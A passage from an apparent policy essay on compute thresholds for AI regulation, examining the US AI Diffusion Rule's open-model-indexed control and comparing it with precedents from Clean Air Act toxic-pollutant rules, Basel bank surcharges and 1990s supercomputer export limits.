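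Suppose a company published an open model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match. The control line would rise to that figure, and a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer need a licence. If researchers then found a way to match the open model with 10^26, the line would stay where it was, because the rule did not let it fall as algorithms improved. BIS wrote the rule this way so that exporters could be certain of their exemption. But a company using the new method could train a closed model with 2.9 × 10^26 operations, make it far better than any open model, and export it without a licence.

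The formula also allowed the open-weight model to come from any country, so a Chinese laboratory could have loosened American export controls by publishing a strong enough one.

This index worked the opposite way from a hazard floor. Once an open-weight model could help someone build a weapon, closed models with the same ability could become exempt from the controls. That makes sense for a rule against theft, but not for one that requires developers to prevent misuse. BIS explicitly abandoned the idea of a floor, arguing that controls on general-purpose models behind the frontier would be ineffective because foreign developers would keep supplying such models.

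The rule counted some of the computation behind model-generated training data, which closed a gap that the European approach leaves partly open. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished text from a single other model, BIS would count the operations that generated the text. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, BIS would add that model's training operations too. Suppose a model was trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, mostly on unpublished text from a model with unpublished weights that was trained with 9 × 10^25. Its total would be at least 1.1 × 10^26, so it would need a licence.

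For chips, BIS used a timetable instead of a formula. Approved data-centre companies outside the closest allies could install up to the equivalent of about 40,000 Nvidia H100s in each country at the start of 2025, rising to about 320,000 in 2027. Officials would review the limits annually after that. BIS chose the figures to keep these clusters about 12 months behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. Publishing three years of limits in advance gave companies certainty that a formula would not, but the forecast could be wrong.

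### What became of the rule

The law firm WilmerHale's summary, *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), reports that BIS believed no existing model met the control on weights. Grok 3 passed 10^26 operations about a month later. The moving part of the rule would have stayed inactive for much longer. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 took about 4 × 10^25 operations, and by Epoch AI's estimates later open-weight leaders such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 took about 6 × 10^24 or fewer, so C would have stayed below 10^26 and the formula would have worked as a fixed threshold.

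Companies never had to comply with the rule, because the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, that it would not enforce it and planned to rescind it. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) notes that Nvidia and other companies had opposed the rule.

A year after the announcement, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the blanket promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the Diffusion Rule, since the government has five years to bring a case. The Bureau of Industry and Security removed the Diffusion Rule from the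 regulations in November 2026, through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

Since nobody enforced the rule, it provides no evidence on whether an indexed control works. It does show that a formula in an agency rule lasts only as long as the administration supports it. A formula written into a statute would be much harder for the next administration to discard. The exemption from public comment let BIS write the rule quickly, but it also left the rule without compromises that might have won over some of its opponents.

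### Air pollution: the best plants first, then the remaining risk

Section 112 of the US Clean Air Act, which governs toxic air pollutants such as benzene and mercury, is the closest precedent for combining a relative standard with a fixed one. From 1970 it had only a risk-based standard, which required the EPA to identify dangerous pollutants and set limits that protected health with an "ample margin of safety". Disputes over how much risk was acceptable, and at what cost, slowed the work, and by 1990 the EPA had regulated only seven pollutants.

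Congress then rewrote the section. It listed 189 pollutants itself and told the EPA to begin with limits based on what the cleanest plants already achieved. In an industry with at least 30 plants, the limit for existing plants must be at least as strict as the average emissions of the cleanest 12%. If an industry has 50 plants and the six cleanest release an average of 2 grams of a pollutant per tonne of product, the other 44 must get down to 2 grams. Within eight years of setting such a limit, the EPA must check whether the remaining emissions endanger health and tighten the limit if they do. For pollutants that may cause cancer, the EPA must scrutinize the emissions further if the most exposed person's lifetime cancer risk is above one in a million.

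The relative limits came much faster than the risk-based ones had. The first set covered well over 100 kinds of industrial site, and the EPA finished it in 2004, nearly four years late. The risk reviews went less well. The first, for coke ovens, appeared in 2005, more than three years after its deadline, and environmental groups have since had to sue to get dozens of others completed.

This record suggests that a hazard floor could be delayed if regulators must prove each danger before they can act. Listing some hazards in the statute, as Congress did with pollutants, would avoid much of the delay. The record also supports Toner and Fist's recommendation to start with the top tier, whose duties don't depend on agreement about risk. But the law would need a firm deadline for setting the floor and a default safeguard that applies if the regulator misses it.

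Even the relative part of section 112 doesn't update automatically. The EPA must review each limit every eight years in light of new technology, but federal judges have held that it needn't recalculate what the best 12% achieve. A limit originally based on what the best plants achieved can therefore stay the same, much as the EU's compute threshold has, while the best plants improve.

Officials have also argued for decades about whether a plant can leave the stricter tier. The strictest limits apply to "major" sources, which can emit at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of several combined. In 1995 the EPA decided that a plant that was major at its first big compliance deadline would stay major permanently. It reversed that policy in 2018, then restored it in 2024 for seven especially persistent pollutants. Congress cancelled the 2024 rule the following year. A hybrid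 raises the same question whenever a model falls behind the frontier, so legislators should specify in the statute which duties the developer keeps.

AI changes far too quickly for an eight-year review cycle. If efficiency improved threefold each year, the compute needed to create a given hazard would fall more than 6,000-fold between reviews. The EPA also regulates factories that stay in one place and release substances it can measure, while anyone can copy an open-weight model and nobody can count the copies.

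Section 112 also ranks plants by how clean they are, whereas a frontier-indexed tier ranks models by how capable they are. A closer parallel would be a rule requiring every developer with a hazardous model to match the security of the best-protected developers, so that the required safeguards improved as the leaders' did.

### Banks scored against one another

International banking rules already combine a fixed minimum with a relative top tier. Every bank under the Basel standards, which regulators from the main financial centres agree together, must have core capital worth at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets. The banks whose failure would do the most damage to the world economy must hold between 1 and 3.5 percentage points more. Regulators find them by scoring each large bank on its size, its links to other banks, the complexity of its business, its cross-border activity and how hard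 it would be to replace. For most indicators:

score = 10,000 × the bank's amount ÷ the total for all banks in the sample

A bank with $3 trillion of a $100 trillion total scores 300 on that indicator. Regulators combine the indicators into an overall score, and a bank with 130 or more joins the top tier. They publish a new list every year, and each list from 2011 to 2024 had between 28 and 30 banks, so the relative score has kept the tier about the same size. This is evidence that a frontier-indexed tier would stay small, though the number of large banks changes much less than the number of capable AI developers.

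The weakness appears when all the banks grow together. If every bank doubled in size, the one in the example would have $6 trillion of a $200 trillion total and still score 300, although its failure would do more damage. The Federal Reserve's 2015 rule for American banks therefore added a second calculation, which multiplies most of the amounts by fixed coefficients based on data from 2012 and 2013. With a fixed coefficient, doubling the amount doubles the indicator's score to 600. Each bank must use whichever method gives the higher surcharge.

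Scores based on the fixed coefficients drift in the other direction, because inflation and ordinary economic growth raise them even if a bank is no more important than before. The Federal Reserve recognised this in 2015 and said it would review the method periodically, but ten years later the original coefficients were still in use. Banks complained that they had to hold more capital merely because they had grown with the economy. A hybrid that used a moving measure for its top tier and a fixed one for its floor would have both problems, and someone would have to correct the fixed measure regularly.

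Some banks also manage their scores by shrinking the relevant business in December, since many of the figures come from the end of the year, and expanding it again in January. In March 2024 the Basel Committee, which writes the standards, proposed using averages over the year instead. AI developers could time training runs and disclosures in the same way.

A bank usually has more than a year to raise the extra capital after it joins the list. This delay is tolerable for banks because their importance changes slowly. In AI, a hazard may drop out of a frontier-indexed tier in 10 months or less, before a 14-month delay would end. Bank regulators also focus mainly on size because a small bank's failure does limited harm, whereas a small developer's model can be as dangerous as a large one's.

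### Computers that outgrew their export controls

In the 1990s, the United States controlled exports of supercomputers, which it defined by how many million theoretical operations they could perform per second (MTOPS). Ordinary computers soon reached the early limits. According to *Legal Considerations*, the Clinton administration had to raise the threshold repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers.

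For civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, the limit rose 27-fold, from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 190,000 in 2002. Congress slowed the process in 1997 by making the president justify each increase and then wait 180 days. That was a long wait for a product that might be obsolete within two years, and Congress cut it to 60 days in 2000.

Eventually, the speed of a single machine stopped being a useful measure because buyers could link many ordinary machines into a cluster that matched a controlled supercomputer. *Legal Considerations* describes several years in which the controls were "ineffective at best". The government adopted a new measure in 2006. Training compute could also become a poor measure of capability as developers gain more from inference and distillation, which is a reason to let an agency change the measure as well as the threshold.

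The limit rose as faster computers came onto the market. A computer that could help design a nuclear warhead in 1996 could still do so in 2002, but by then much faster machines were exempt. A permanent floor would have kept that computer under control, but only by restricting machines that offices and universities around the world were buying. Officials would then have faced the problem Toner raises in objecting to fixed-capability targets.

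The comparison with the computer threshold probably understates how hard AI thresholds are to maintain. A manufacturer could calculate a computer's theoretical speed from its design, and chips improved at a fairly steady rate. An AI regulator has to estimate how much compute a dangerous skill needs, and one new training method can change that estimate within months. Manufacturers also wanted the computer threshold raised, so commercial pressure favored the change that was needed. The screening line for a hazard floor has to fall, which will cover more companies each year and give them reason to lobby against it.
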